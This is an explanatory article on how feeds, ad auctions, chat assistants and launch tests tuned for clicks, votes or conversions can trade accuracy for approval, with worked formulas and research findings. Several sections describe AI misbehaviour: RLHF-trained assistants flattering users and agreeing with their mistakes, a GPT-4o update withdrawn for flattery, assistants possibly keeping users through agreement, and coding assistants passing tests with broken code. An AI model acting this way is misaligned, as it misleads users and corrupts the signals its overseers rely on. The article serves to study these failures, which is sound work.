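# Systems tuned for clicks, votes or conversions: how to tell which ones trade accuracy for approval, and what has been tried against it

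## What it means to tune a system for clicks, votes or conversions

Recommendation feeds, advertising systems and chat assistants select the few things a person sees from the many they could show. Their operators usually guide the selection with approval signals, which are measured signs of what people approve of, such as clicks on items, upvotes on answers and purchases from ads. One such signal is the conversion, the action an advertiser or seller wants, usually a purchase, a sign-up or an installation. Tuning a system means changing it so that a chosen signal rises, whether by training a model, adjusting a ranking formula or picking which of two versions to launch.

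An invented case shows how this can go wrong. A newspaper has a story about a trial in which a blood-pressure drug slightly lowered patients' risk of dementia. An editor writes two headlines, "Blood-pressure drug linked to small fall in dementia risk" and "Common pill stops dementia, doctors find", and the website shows each to 10,000 readers. The first gets 300 clicks and the second 520, so the software puts the second on the front page for everyone. The software counted correctly and worked as intended, but the winning headline is false. The 9,480 people who saw it without clicking were left with only the false claim, which a click count can't measure.

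Accuracy here means whether what a headline, ad or answer states or implies is true. User value means how good the item turns out to be for the person, judged with full information and on reflection. The newspaper can't easily observe either, so it uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning what people do with content in normal use, such as clicking, watching, replying, sharing and coming back. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) lists ways in which engagement misleads: people reply because a post made them angry, click because they need more information to judge an item, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

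They do not conclude that engagement is worthless. In their statistical model of the behaviour of millions of Twitter users, retweets were stronger evidence than replies that a user valued a post, and replies were stronger evidence than clicks. Choosing the newspaper's headline by clicks would also have worked well if both headlines had been accurate, since the winner might simply have been clearer. So knowing that an operator tunes for an approval signal is not enough to tell whether accuracy suffers.

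### Three complaints that need different evidence

Critics of these systems tend to treat three different complaints as one. The first is that the content is false. The second is that people later regret what they clicked, watched or bought. The third is that the content is divisive or compulsive, setting people against each other or keeping them scrolling longer than they meant to.

One of these complaints can easily apply without the others. A true report of a politician's insult can enrage everyone who reads it. Someone can lose a night's sleep to accurate history videos. A person who takes a useless supplement, feels fine and leaves five stars has no regrets, because nobody told them the supplement did nothing, which is why the definition of user value includes full information. The complaints also require different checks. Falsehood requires fact-checkers, regret requires asking people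 afterwards, divisiveness requires measuring hostility, and compulsion requires measuring time spent.

Much of the best-known evidence concerns the second and third complaints. A 2023 audit of Twitter's feed measured anger and users' stated preferences but did not test whether the tweets were true. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study of ragebait, posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. Ragebait may well be false more often than other posts, but that would have to be measured separately.

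### The ranking score

A feed is the work of a recommender system, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe as an algorithm that selects, filters and personalises content. The common design has two steps. A model first predicts, for one viewer and one post, how likely the viewer is to take each of several actions. A formula then adds the predictions up:

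score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the operator sets. The feed shows the highest scores first, so the weights are the clearest indication of what it is tuned for.

X, formerly Twitter, is the best public example. X describes the final score in its For You feed as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, and on 13 August 2026 it published the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news report, listed the main ones:

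| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it already has. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim that came from dividing 234 by 0.5 and spread so quickly that X added a correction to the code the next day. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so the report term needs a huge weight to affect the score at all. For the same reason, a large positive weight may partly reflect how rare an action is rather than how much the operator values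 it.

X has also documented a change to one weight. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent blogger's walk-through of the code, describes a bonus of 15, added to the usual reply weight of 5, for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. Suppose a viewer could see two posts, an argumentative one from a stranger and an ordinary one from a mutual follow. The scores below use X's real weights and invented probabilities.

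| Term | Stranger's post | Friend's post, reply weight 5 | Friend's post, reply weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 | 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.100 |
| Reply | 0.06 × 5 = 0.300 | 0.02 × 5 = 0.100 | 0.02 × 20 = 0.400 |
| "Not interested" | 0.001 × −43.2 = −0.043 | 0.0005 × −43.2 = −0.022 | 0.0005 × −43.2 = −0.022 |
| Sum | 0.277 | 0.178 | 0.478 |
| After X's 0.75 multiplier for accounts the viewer does not follow | 0.208 | 0.178 | 0.478 |

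Before the change, the stranger's post ranks first. Afterwards, the friend's post ranks first by a wide margin, although the posts and the viewer's predicted behaviour are the same.

X made this change to reduce ragebait. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in a post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, because angry replies led people to see more of the same. He put the boost at "15x", but the published configuration adds 15, which makes the weight four times as large. He also claimed that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, and Engadget's writer answered that his own feed suggested otherwise. Even if Bier is right, the change addresses divisiveness, not accuracy. No term in the sum measures truth, so a friend's false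 rumour earns the same bonus as a friend's true news.

After computing the sum, X scales down repeated posts by one author, boosts an occasional post by a little-known account, and reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ. Separate filters remove some posts, including spam and malicious links.

### The ad auction

Stray and colleagues note that even services funded by advertising often use separate recommenders, with different objectives, for content and ads. A reader may therefore learn nothing about an operator's ads from what it reveals about its feed.

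Every time a slot comes free, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want it. The marketing firm behind Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?* gives the general form for Meta, the owner of Facebook:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for the result it wants, and the estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this viewer will deliver that result. Meta's *Bidding overview* confirms that the auction combines the two. Marin Software's *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*, a less authoritative source, says quality draws on several sources, including feedback from people who view or hide the ad.

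Suppose two sellers of the same sleeping aid each bid $40 for a purchase. The honest ad says that some people fall asleep a little sooner, and the platform predicts that 0.5% of viewers will buy. The misleading ad promises to cure insomnia in three nights, and its predicted rate is 0.8%. The quality term is worth 8 cents for the honest ad and 2 cents for the misleading one. The honest ad therefore scores 0.005 × $40 + $0.08 = $0.28, and the misleading ad scores 0.008 × $40 + $0.02 = $0.34. The misleading ad wins, and would still win with any bid above $32.50, so the false promise lets its seller beat the honest one with a lower bid. To reverse the result at equal bids, the platform would have to set the two quality terms more than 12 cents apart. Viewer feedback may not create a gap that large, because people who believe the promise have no reason to hide the ad.

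Advertisers on Meta set the target by entering the action they want in a field named "optimization_goal" in the company's *Ads and Commerce* documentation. The system then bids high for viewers likely to take that action and low for the rest. Two campaigns with identical text can therefore have different targets, such as clicks for one and sales for the other.

### The training reward

A chat assistant has no list of posts to rank. It writes its answers, and the tuning happens earlier, while the developer trains the model. In the standard method people compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

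P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The model can learn only what influenced the people making the comparisons. If they could not check a claim about tax law and went by its confident tone, the score will reflect confidence.

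Next the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, with a brake:

objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model, original model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is zero when the two models are identical and rises when the trained model often gives answers that the original rarely gave. The factor β sets how heavily the developers penalize this drift. They add the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the trained model will learn to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly.

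At the optimum of this trade-off, the trained model gives each answer with its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The original model gives a frank answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, and people prefer the flattering answer in 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a one-point lead in reward. With β at 1, training raises the flattering answer's share from 20% to 40%. With β at 0.5 it reaches 65%, and at 0.25 it reaches 93%. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it is the same for equal moves towards truth and towards flattery.

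Developers can get the preferences from the votes of ordinary users or from sales figures, as well as from hired raters. Meta trained AdLlama, a model that writes ad text, using a reward model fitted to the click rates of past ads.

### The launch decision

Before releasing a new version to everyone, the operator usually runs an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. An operator who then releases the version with more clicks or better ratings has tuned the system for that signal, even if nobody changed a ranking weight or a reward model. Many such launches can add up to a large change in the product. OpenAI released its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after A/B tests in which users seemed to like it, and withdrew it within days because it flattered them.

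Launch decisions tend to favour approval over accuracy because approval is measured on far more answers. Suppose two versions of an assistant each go to a million users, who see one answer apiece, and 4.0% give the old version a thumbs-up against 4.3% for the new one. The gap is more than ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Staff have also checked 500 answers from each version by hand and found errors in 8% of the old and 10% of the new. That gap is only about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of that size, they would have to check some 3,200 answers per version. The people deciding therefore weigh a clear gain in approval against a loss of accuracy that may not exist, and they will often launch the new version.

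### What creators and advertisers learn

Tuning also works indirectly, through the people who supply the content, because they watch what gets reach and make more of it. X published its weights on 13 August 2026, and by 17 August Social Media Today was relaying posting advice based on them, including the claim that a copied link counts for 40 times as much as a like. On 28 August, Houghton (2026) explained to musicians and marketers in *X Opens Algorithm* how reply loops and link penalties affect promotion. Such readers act on the formula as they understand it. Advice that treats the weights as points per action can lead people to beg for copied links, whether or not begging increases their reach.

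Advertisers learn what works more directly, because Meta reports results to them for each goal. A seller who tries ten versions of an ad and keeps the one that performs best is tuning by hand, and can do so without considering whether the ad's claim is true.

Some operators try to discourage engagement bait. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick, who read X's code with AI help, reports that by early December 2026 X had begun to label posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. The stated effect is that predicted replies no longer count towards a labelled post's rank, but he could not confirm that the last switch for this change was on.

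This route makes testing harder. An experiment that ranks the same pool of posts in two ways can show which ranking favours false posts. But it will miss any falsehoods that people wrote because of the ranking, since those are already in the pool that both versions use.

### Establishing the target

Someone judging a deployed system can ask its operator different questions about each of the four places, and can often find part of the answer in public sources.

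| Place | What to ask the operator | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Which actions does the model predict, what weight does each carry now, and what happens after the sum? | Published code and configuration files; engineering papers |
| Ad auction | Which goal did the advertiser select, and what goes into the quality term? | The campaign's goal setting, which the advertiser can read off |
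| Training reward | Who compared the answers, could they check facts, and do user votes or sales enter the score? | The developer's paper or technical report on the model |
| Launch decision | Which metrics decided the last few launches, and has anyone stopped one over accuracy? | Release notes, accounts of withdrawn versions, papers that report A/B tests |

If an operator says "we optimise for quality", the next question is how it measures quality, because optimising a quality score built from clicks still means optimising for clicks.

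Published code can also be incomplete or out of date. Twitter's 2023 release left out key parameters, as CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* pointed out. The release's most useful content was a list of weights in a side document, where a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. In August 2026, a reply counted as much as 5. Operators change such weights often, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, so a weight is of little use without its date.

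A single weight also means little without the others. Mick reports that X's penalty for a predicted "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in early December. Over the same period, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 likes to 79, although the raw increase looks like a stricter feed.

Publication also doesn't prove that the company runs the same code on its servers. Several commenters raised this doubt under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's head of product at the time of the release, said that outsiders can run some components themselves, such as the ranker, which partly addresses the doubt. Researchers can see how the published ranker behaves, but not whether it produced a given user's feed.

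The most serious limit is that the weights don't show what the model predicts. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that the feed's preferences are now in the trained model rather than in readable rules. It says the model has learned from past behaviour which posts draw reactions, and that anger draws them quickly. Two feeds that give each action the same weight could therefore favour quite different posts. The weights show which actions the operator wants, but finding out what kind of content produces those actions requires testing the running system.

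## Predicting whether a system will trade accuracy for approval

Tests of a running system are slow and often need the operator's help, so it is useful to know beforehand whether to expect a loss of accuracy. One answer is that the fault comes with the method. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that ranking algorithms have a structural mismatch between what they optimise and what people want. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements, and more alike from one person to the next, so a model that learns to predict behaviour learns those reactions best. Her paper is about wellbeing and polarisation, and it reports no new data. To reach the same conclusion about accuracy, the argument needs four premises:

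1. The approval signal is a proxy for accuracy.
2. Approval and accuracy come apart for some of the outputs the system could show or write.
3. Tuning favours those outputs.
4. Nothing else in the system holds them back.

If all four are true of a system, it will give up accuracy for approval. The first is true of almost every approval signal, but the other three are true of only some systems.

### Where the general argument can fail

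Approval and accuracy clearly diverge on feeds. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Many of them had found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement scored worse on their company's own quality measures, especially in politics and health, though they said this does not happen everywhere. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a reason. Engagement measures immediate appeal, which works for jokes and pictures because viewers can judge them fully on the spot. Cunningham compares ranking factual claims this way to selling apples only by their looks, which would fill the shops with attractive but bland apples. Viewers can't see at once whether a claim is true, so the ranking favours the most intriguing claims whether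 or not they are true.

Whether tuning favours the bad outputs depends on how they score against the good ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for chat assistants. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the reward-model training described earlier, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Since this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), it follows that

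change in the share of flattering answers = p(1 − p) × (F − H) / M

Here p is the original share of flattering answers, F and H are the average multipliers for flattering and honest answers, and M is the average over all answers. Flattery grows only if F exceeds H. The increase also depends on p(1 − p), so the same training that took the model in the business-plan example from 20% flattery to 40% would take a model that starts at 1% only to 2.7%.

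They then checked how often real reward models score flattery above correction. For questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As they drew more replies and kept the highest-scoring one, flattery rose on those questions and fell on the others, so the same reward model can make an assistant less accurate on some questions and more accurate on others. Although agreement scored higher on only a minority of questions, a model fully trained on the reward agreed with users' mistakes more often over the whole set than it had before.

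### The arithmetic of picking what people approve

A simple model shows how bad the relation between appeal and accuracy has to be before tuning does damage. Give every candidate output two numbers and add them:

approval = quality + appeal

Quality here means accuracy on a numerical scale. Appeal is everything else that wins approval, such as a confident tone or an outrageous headline. Both follow bell curves with an average of zero. Write σ_Q and σ_A for their standard deviations and ρ for the correlation between them. If the system draws n candidates and shows the one with the highest approval, then

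expected quality = m × (σ_Q² + ρσ_Qσ_A) / √(σ_Q² + σ_A² + 2ρσ_Qσ_A)

The winner's approval is on average m standard deviations above the mean, and the fraction converts that lead into quality. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) approximate m as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ for n candidates. For 100 candidates this gives 2.50, close to the exact 2.51.

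The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. Picking by approval raises expected quality when ρ is above −σ_Q/σ_A. The table uses a standard deviation of 1 for quality and 2 for appeal, so the threshold is −0.5.

| Correlation between appeal and quality | Expected quality of the most approved of 100 |
|---|---|
| +0.3 | 1.61 |
| 0 | 1.12 |
| −0.3 | 0.51 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
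| −0.6 | −0.31 |
| −0.8 | −1.12 |

A random pick would have an expected quality of 0, and picking by quality itself would give 2.51. At zero correlation the system gains accuracy, but less than half of what it could have gained. At −0.6 it loses accuracy, and the operator would do better to pick at random. Critics often present evidence that a system gained less than it could have as if it showed a loss. One example is Lerman's use of MusicLab, an experiment that ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads. The songs' quality predicted their popularity poorly because songs that were lucky early on went on to attract more downloads. This shows that the ranking could have done better, but not that it favoured worse songs.

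Selecting from more candidates enlarges the gain or loss in quality. With 10,000 candidates instead of 100, expected quality rises from 1.12 to 1.72 at zero correlation and falls from −0.31 to −0.48 at a correlation of −0.6. An operator that improves its optimiser without changing the signal should therefore expect a larger gain or a larger loss, depending on which it already had.

The threshold also depends on how well people can check a claim. If they notice only a tenth of the differences in quality, approval becomes 0.1 × quality + appeal, and the threshold moves from −0.5 to −0.05. Even a slight tendency for false claims to be more exciting can then turn a gain into a loss. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a similar result and call the outcome benign, because the goal keeps rising as the proxy does. But they assume that the goal varies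 more than the error in the proxy, which makes a loss impossible. That assumption is doubtful wherever people approve claims they can't check.

Bell curves also allow for very few extreme values. Suppose one candidate in 20 has a hook so strong that it beats every candidate without one. The winner then nearly always comes from the five or so candidates with hooks, and at zero correlation its expected quality drops from 1.12 to about 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse such heavy-tailed errors, in which huge values are rare but not negligible. They estimate that even a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal can become counterproductive when used to select a group smaller than about the top half.

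If quality and approval follow bell curves, the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations, is m times the correlation between the two. An evaluator can estimate that correlation without measuring appeal separately, by having fact-checkers score a random sample of candidates. The sample must come from everything the system could have shown. Cunningham points out that a feed that penalises poor posts shows them only when they are very engaging, so engagement and quality will look negatively correlated among the posts people saw, even if they are unrelated in the full pool.

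### People who approve what they do not want

Approval can also mislead when people know what they are getting. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who has finished a bowl of potato chips. The host may be wrong to conclude that the guest wants more, although the same conclusion about salad would be safe. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's benefit counts. The operator means well but can see only how long users stay.

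Four quantities describe a visit. Each item is worth v to the reflective self for as long as its interest lasts, and the time spent on an item would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to go on with probability q. The impulsive self takes another item with probability p, which the model calls moreishness. The averages are

length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

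The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the extra ones, which bring it nothing and cost W apiece. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away. With v at 2 and W at 1:

| Content | q | p | Length of visit | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
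| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Better content lengthens the visit from 5 items to 10, and more moreish content, which is harder to stop consuming, lengthens it from 5 to 9. An operator that tracks only length would count both changes as successes, although better content doubles the user's benefit and more moreish content removes most of it. If the operator keeps making content more moreish, visits lengthen until the user suddenly stops visiting.

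Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content producing the longest visits can differ from the content that benefits users most for only two reasons. Either the more engaging content is more moreish, or it holds interest for longer while giving less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Engagement is therefore a fair guide to benefit when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p (moreishness) never exceeds 0.05 and v (value per item) stays within 0.1 of 2, the user of a system that maximises engagement loses at most about 1.1 in benefit, when the best possible visit is five items long and worth about 5.

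To find out which case applies, they also suggest that the operator survey people after their visits and plot satisfaction against how long each visit lasted. If satisfaction rises and then falls as visits get longer, the content is probably valuable but moreish.

The survey would be far better at detecting content that users regret viewing than content that is false. The model assumes that users know what the content is worth to them on average, but someone who believes a false story does not know this and may report that a long visit was satisfying.

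Users can also try to train the feed by ignoring what tempts them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models how much foresight a user needs to steer an engagement-driven algorithm towards their own interests. Training the feed this way is an extra burden on people who already struggle to resist their impulses.

### Creators who choose between quality and tricks

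So far the candidates have been fixed, but creators respond to whatever the system rewards. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest in which each creator decides how much quality and how many tricks to put into one item. In the simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

benefit to the user = quality − tricks/t + b

cost to the creator = quality + g × tricks

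The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and b is the benefit of an item made with no effort. The factor g is below 1, so tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does. Users refuse any item whose benefit is below zero, and the system shows the most engaging of the rest.

If t and b are both 1 and tricks such as sensationalism are free, a plain article with quality 0.5 gives the reader a benefit of 1.5 and scores 0.5 on engagement. A rival article with the same quality and 1.5 units of sensationalism gives the reader a benefit of 0 but scores 2, so the system picks it. Every creator has the same incentive, so competition pushes the reader's benefit down to zero. If the system picked at random, creators would gain nothing from tricks or extra quality, and the reader would get b, which is 1.

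Immorlica and colleagues prove that whenever users are all alike and b is positive, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending at random. With two kinds of user, either method can leave users better off. The paper defines "quality" as effort that helps users, such as fact-checking. Accuracy can therefore affect both quality and tricks, since careful reporting counts as quality and a false headline counts as a trick.

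Creators who use more tricks also need more quality, or readers would skip the item. The best-researched articles should therefore have the most sensational headlines, and a feed that carries well-made work may still reward clickbait. The evidence for this predicted link between tricks and quality is thin. Using survey data from the 2023 audit of Twitter's feed, Immorlica and colleagues treated anger as the trick and likes as the measure of quality. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But a like is itself an approval signal, so the result may show only that anger earns likes.

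A less intuitive result is that, when users are alike, the average quality of what they consume falls as tricks take more effort, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that operators might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the work of guessing them. This is a reason to doubt that X did harm by publishing its weights, but it depends on users being alike. When tolerance for tricks varies widely, quality can fall towards zero even if tricks take no effort.

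The contest also depends on users being able to see tricks and refuse them. Cunningham's account of publishers covers lies that readers can't spot. Honest publishers run their most clickable true headline, while dishonest ones run their most clickable headline, true or false. Suppose each can think of ten headlines for a story, five of them true, and truth doesn't affect clicks. On average, the honest publisher's best headline is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in clickability, and the dishonest publisher's best is 1.54. The most clickable published headlines will therefore be false unusually often, even though truth and clicks were unrelated among all the headlines publishers could have written. Readers learn to distrust exciting headlines but keep clicking because some are true, so false ones keep appearing.

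### Whether losing users corrects the fault

Operators have a strong reply to these models. People who keep getting rubbish eventually leave, and losing a user costs far more than a click is worth, so a company that thinks ahead should fix the problem for its own benefit. Cunningham agrees with much of this, writing that platforms value engagement mainly as a means to retention (people coming back) and would give up a good deal of engagement for more retention.

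Platforms' own experiments support him. Facebook gave one group of users a feed ranked with fewer of its quality terms, and the largest effect came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads. Cunningham and colleagues report that this group was more active after a month, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but less active after two years. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, had recovered by three months, and then rose above that of users who kept the old ranking.

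The correction is real but slow. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, according to the same workshop. Judged on activity alone, such a test would probably have favoured dropping Facebook's clickbait penalty and rejecting YouTube's change. To avoid these mistakes, an operator has to keep a holdout for months and act on the result.

How much accuracy the correction restores depends on whether accuracy itself brings people back. Cunningham gives a formula for predicting an item's effect on retention from its engagement e and quality q, all on standardised scales:

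retention = [(ρ_e − γρ_q) × e + (ρ_q − γρ_e) × q] / (1 − γ²)

Here ρ_e and ρ_q are the correlations of retention with engagement and with quality, and γ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Let ρ_e be 0.5 and γ be −0.3, both invented. Picking the best of 100 items by engagement alone gives an expected quality of −0.75. Picking by predicted retention gives:

| Correlation between quality and retention | Expected quality of the pick |
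|---|---|
| +0.2 | +0.81 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −1.00 |

If accurate items bring people back, tuning for retention restores the accuracy lost by tuning for clicks. If people never discover which items were false, tuning for retention prevents further loss but doesn't improve accuracy. If false items bring people back, it is worse than tuning for clicks.

Clickbait probably belongs in the top row, because readers find out within seconds that the article doesn't deliver. Political falsehood may well belong in the bottom row. Cunningham separates low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content, such as abuse, nudity and hyper-partisan politics, and says that platforms often lose users when they demote the latter. Misinformation has features of both. Its falsehood should drive people away, but it often supports their political prejudices, which may keep them.

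The formula also requires a measure of quality, which operators have been reluctant to build because judging quality is more open-ended and politically risky than predicting clicks, a well-defined engineering problem. Cunningham says that in 2020 Facebook told its feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality". Asking users to judge quality doesn't always work, because in his experience people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time.

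Retention is hard to tune for directly, so an operator that tries is usually tuning for another proxy. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are sparse, come late and are only partly caused by any one recommendation. In its data, only about 4% of barely active users moved to a lasting higher level of activity. The paper therefore looks for early behaviour that predicts such a change. Saving items was a reliable sign, while several shallower signals changed from positive to negative once the analysis controlled for how much each user had seen.

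All of this evidence comes from feeds that people visit daily. A seller who needs each customer only once loses little when they don't return. Chat assistants do depend on returning users, but the blog post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* hypothesizes that launch tests will push assistants towards keeping users in ways other than being helpful, and proposes ways to measure this. If this is right, retention is part of the problem for assistants, since a person may well return to one that always agrees.

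### Four questions to ask of a system

These results reduce to a short checklist.

1. **Can people verify the claim when they approve it?** If they can, accuracy is part of what they approve. If they can't, a slight link between appeal and falsehood is enough to cause a loss.
2. **Does the cost of a false claim come later?** A signal that the system records before the cost arrives can't reflect it.
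3. **Is appeal cheaper to produce than quality?** If it is, whoever supplies the content will use more of it, whether that is a creator, an advertiser or the model itself.
4. **Does any other signal push back?** It has to respond to accuracy and be strong enough to change which output wins.

The first question matters most, because if people can check everything important on the spot, the other three hardly affect accuracy, though the system may still waste their time. The table applies the checklist to five typical systems. Its last column contains predictions, which a test could prove wrong.

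| System | Verify at the time? | Cost comes later? | Appeal cheaper? | What pushes back | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed ranked by engagement | Jokes and pictures yes; news and health claims mostly no | Yes, if the reader ever finds out | Yes; a headline takes minutes, reporting takes days | Quality penalties; slow loss of users | Loss likely on news and health, little elsewhere |
| Ad tuned for conversions | Rarely before buying | Yes, after payment | Yes; a promise costs a sentence | Ad review, hidden ads, refunds | Loss likely for products that buyers can't judge |
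| Chat assistant tuned on ratings | Often no, since people ask what they don't know | Yes, when they act on the answer | Yes; agreeing takes no research | Expert raters, factual tests | Loss likely where the user has shown a view; gains possible elsewhere |
| Job recommender tuned on clicks | Job title yes; real pay and conditions no | Yes, after applying or starting | Yes; an employer can inflate a title or pay range | Interviews, hires, staff who stay | Depends on whether those later outcomes enter the score |
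| Coding assistant graded by tests | Yes, for what the tests cover | Yes, for what they miss | Sometimes; code can be written to pass the tests alone | Hidden tests, code review | Small loss where tests are thorough |

Whether the job recommender trades accuracy for approval can depend on which signal it is tuned to. A click shows that a listing looked attractive. An interview shows that the employer was really hiring and found the applicant plausible, and a worker who is still in the job after six months has seen the real pay and conditions. An operator that moves from the first signal to the last gets far better information, but on far fewer cases and much later.

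The coding assistant differs from the others because its signal measures correctness directly. Shapira and colleagues argue that if this kind of reward favours bad outputs, the person who specified the check made a mistake, whereas a reward fitted to human choices can favour bad outputs because of mistakes by the people choosing. If the assistant passes tests with broken code, its developer can write better tests, but if raters prefer flattery, collecting more of their ratings will reproduce that preference.

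## Testing a recommendation feed

According to the checklist, a feed ranked by engagement should lose accuracy on news and health but little elsewhere. Testing this requires a second feed for comparison and a way to score the posts in both. Most studies compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts the person follows. They vary more in what they score, but most have measured anger, hostility or political leaning, and few have measured anything close to accuracy.

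### Three designs, from weakest to strongest

One design collects both feeds for the same user at the same moment. The user, the accounts they follow and the day's news are then identical, so any difference between the posts comes from the platform's selection. Researchers can recruit real users or run their own accounts, known as sock puppets. Sock puppets are cheaper and easier to control, but most follow a crude script.

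Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used AI agents to run 1,120 accounts on X. Each agent had one of 14 personas and decided post by post whether to like, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Over 24 days in November 2024, the ranked feed showed these accounts more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. Agents with the same persona behaved alike, so the researchers could also change only the age, gender or location on a profile and see how the feed changed. These changes made almost no difference on average, but they shifted some personas' feeds in one direction and others in the opposite direction. The audit covered divisiveness and political slant but not accuracy.

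The chronological feed is a biased baseline. It favours whoever posts most often, and people follow many of the accounts in it because the ranking once showed them a post. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), a review, adds that a chronological feed still carries posts that other people found through the ranked feed and passed on. Comparing the two feeds can therefore understate the damage the ranking does.

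A difference in content also doesn't show that the ranking works against users, who may like angry posts. The second design therefore adds a survey. The researcher mixes posts from both feeds and asks the user about each one, including whether they want to see more like it. This separates posts people want from posts they merely react to. Like other user surveys, it can't reliably detect falsehood.

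The strongest design randomly assigns people to feeds and measures them weeks later. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is an effect of the feed. This design requires thousands of participants who stay on their assigned feeds. A finer version changes only one thing in the existing ranking. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers randomly gave 9,386 social media users in 2024 either their normal feeds or one of five re-ranked versions. Four of these were designed to reduce polarisation and one to increase knowledge of the news.

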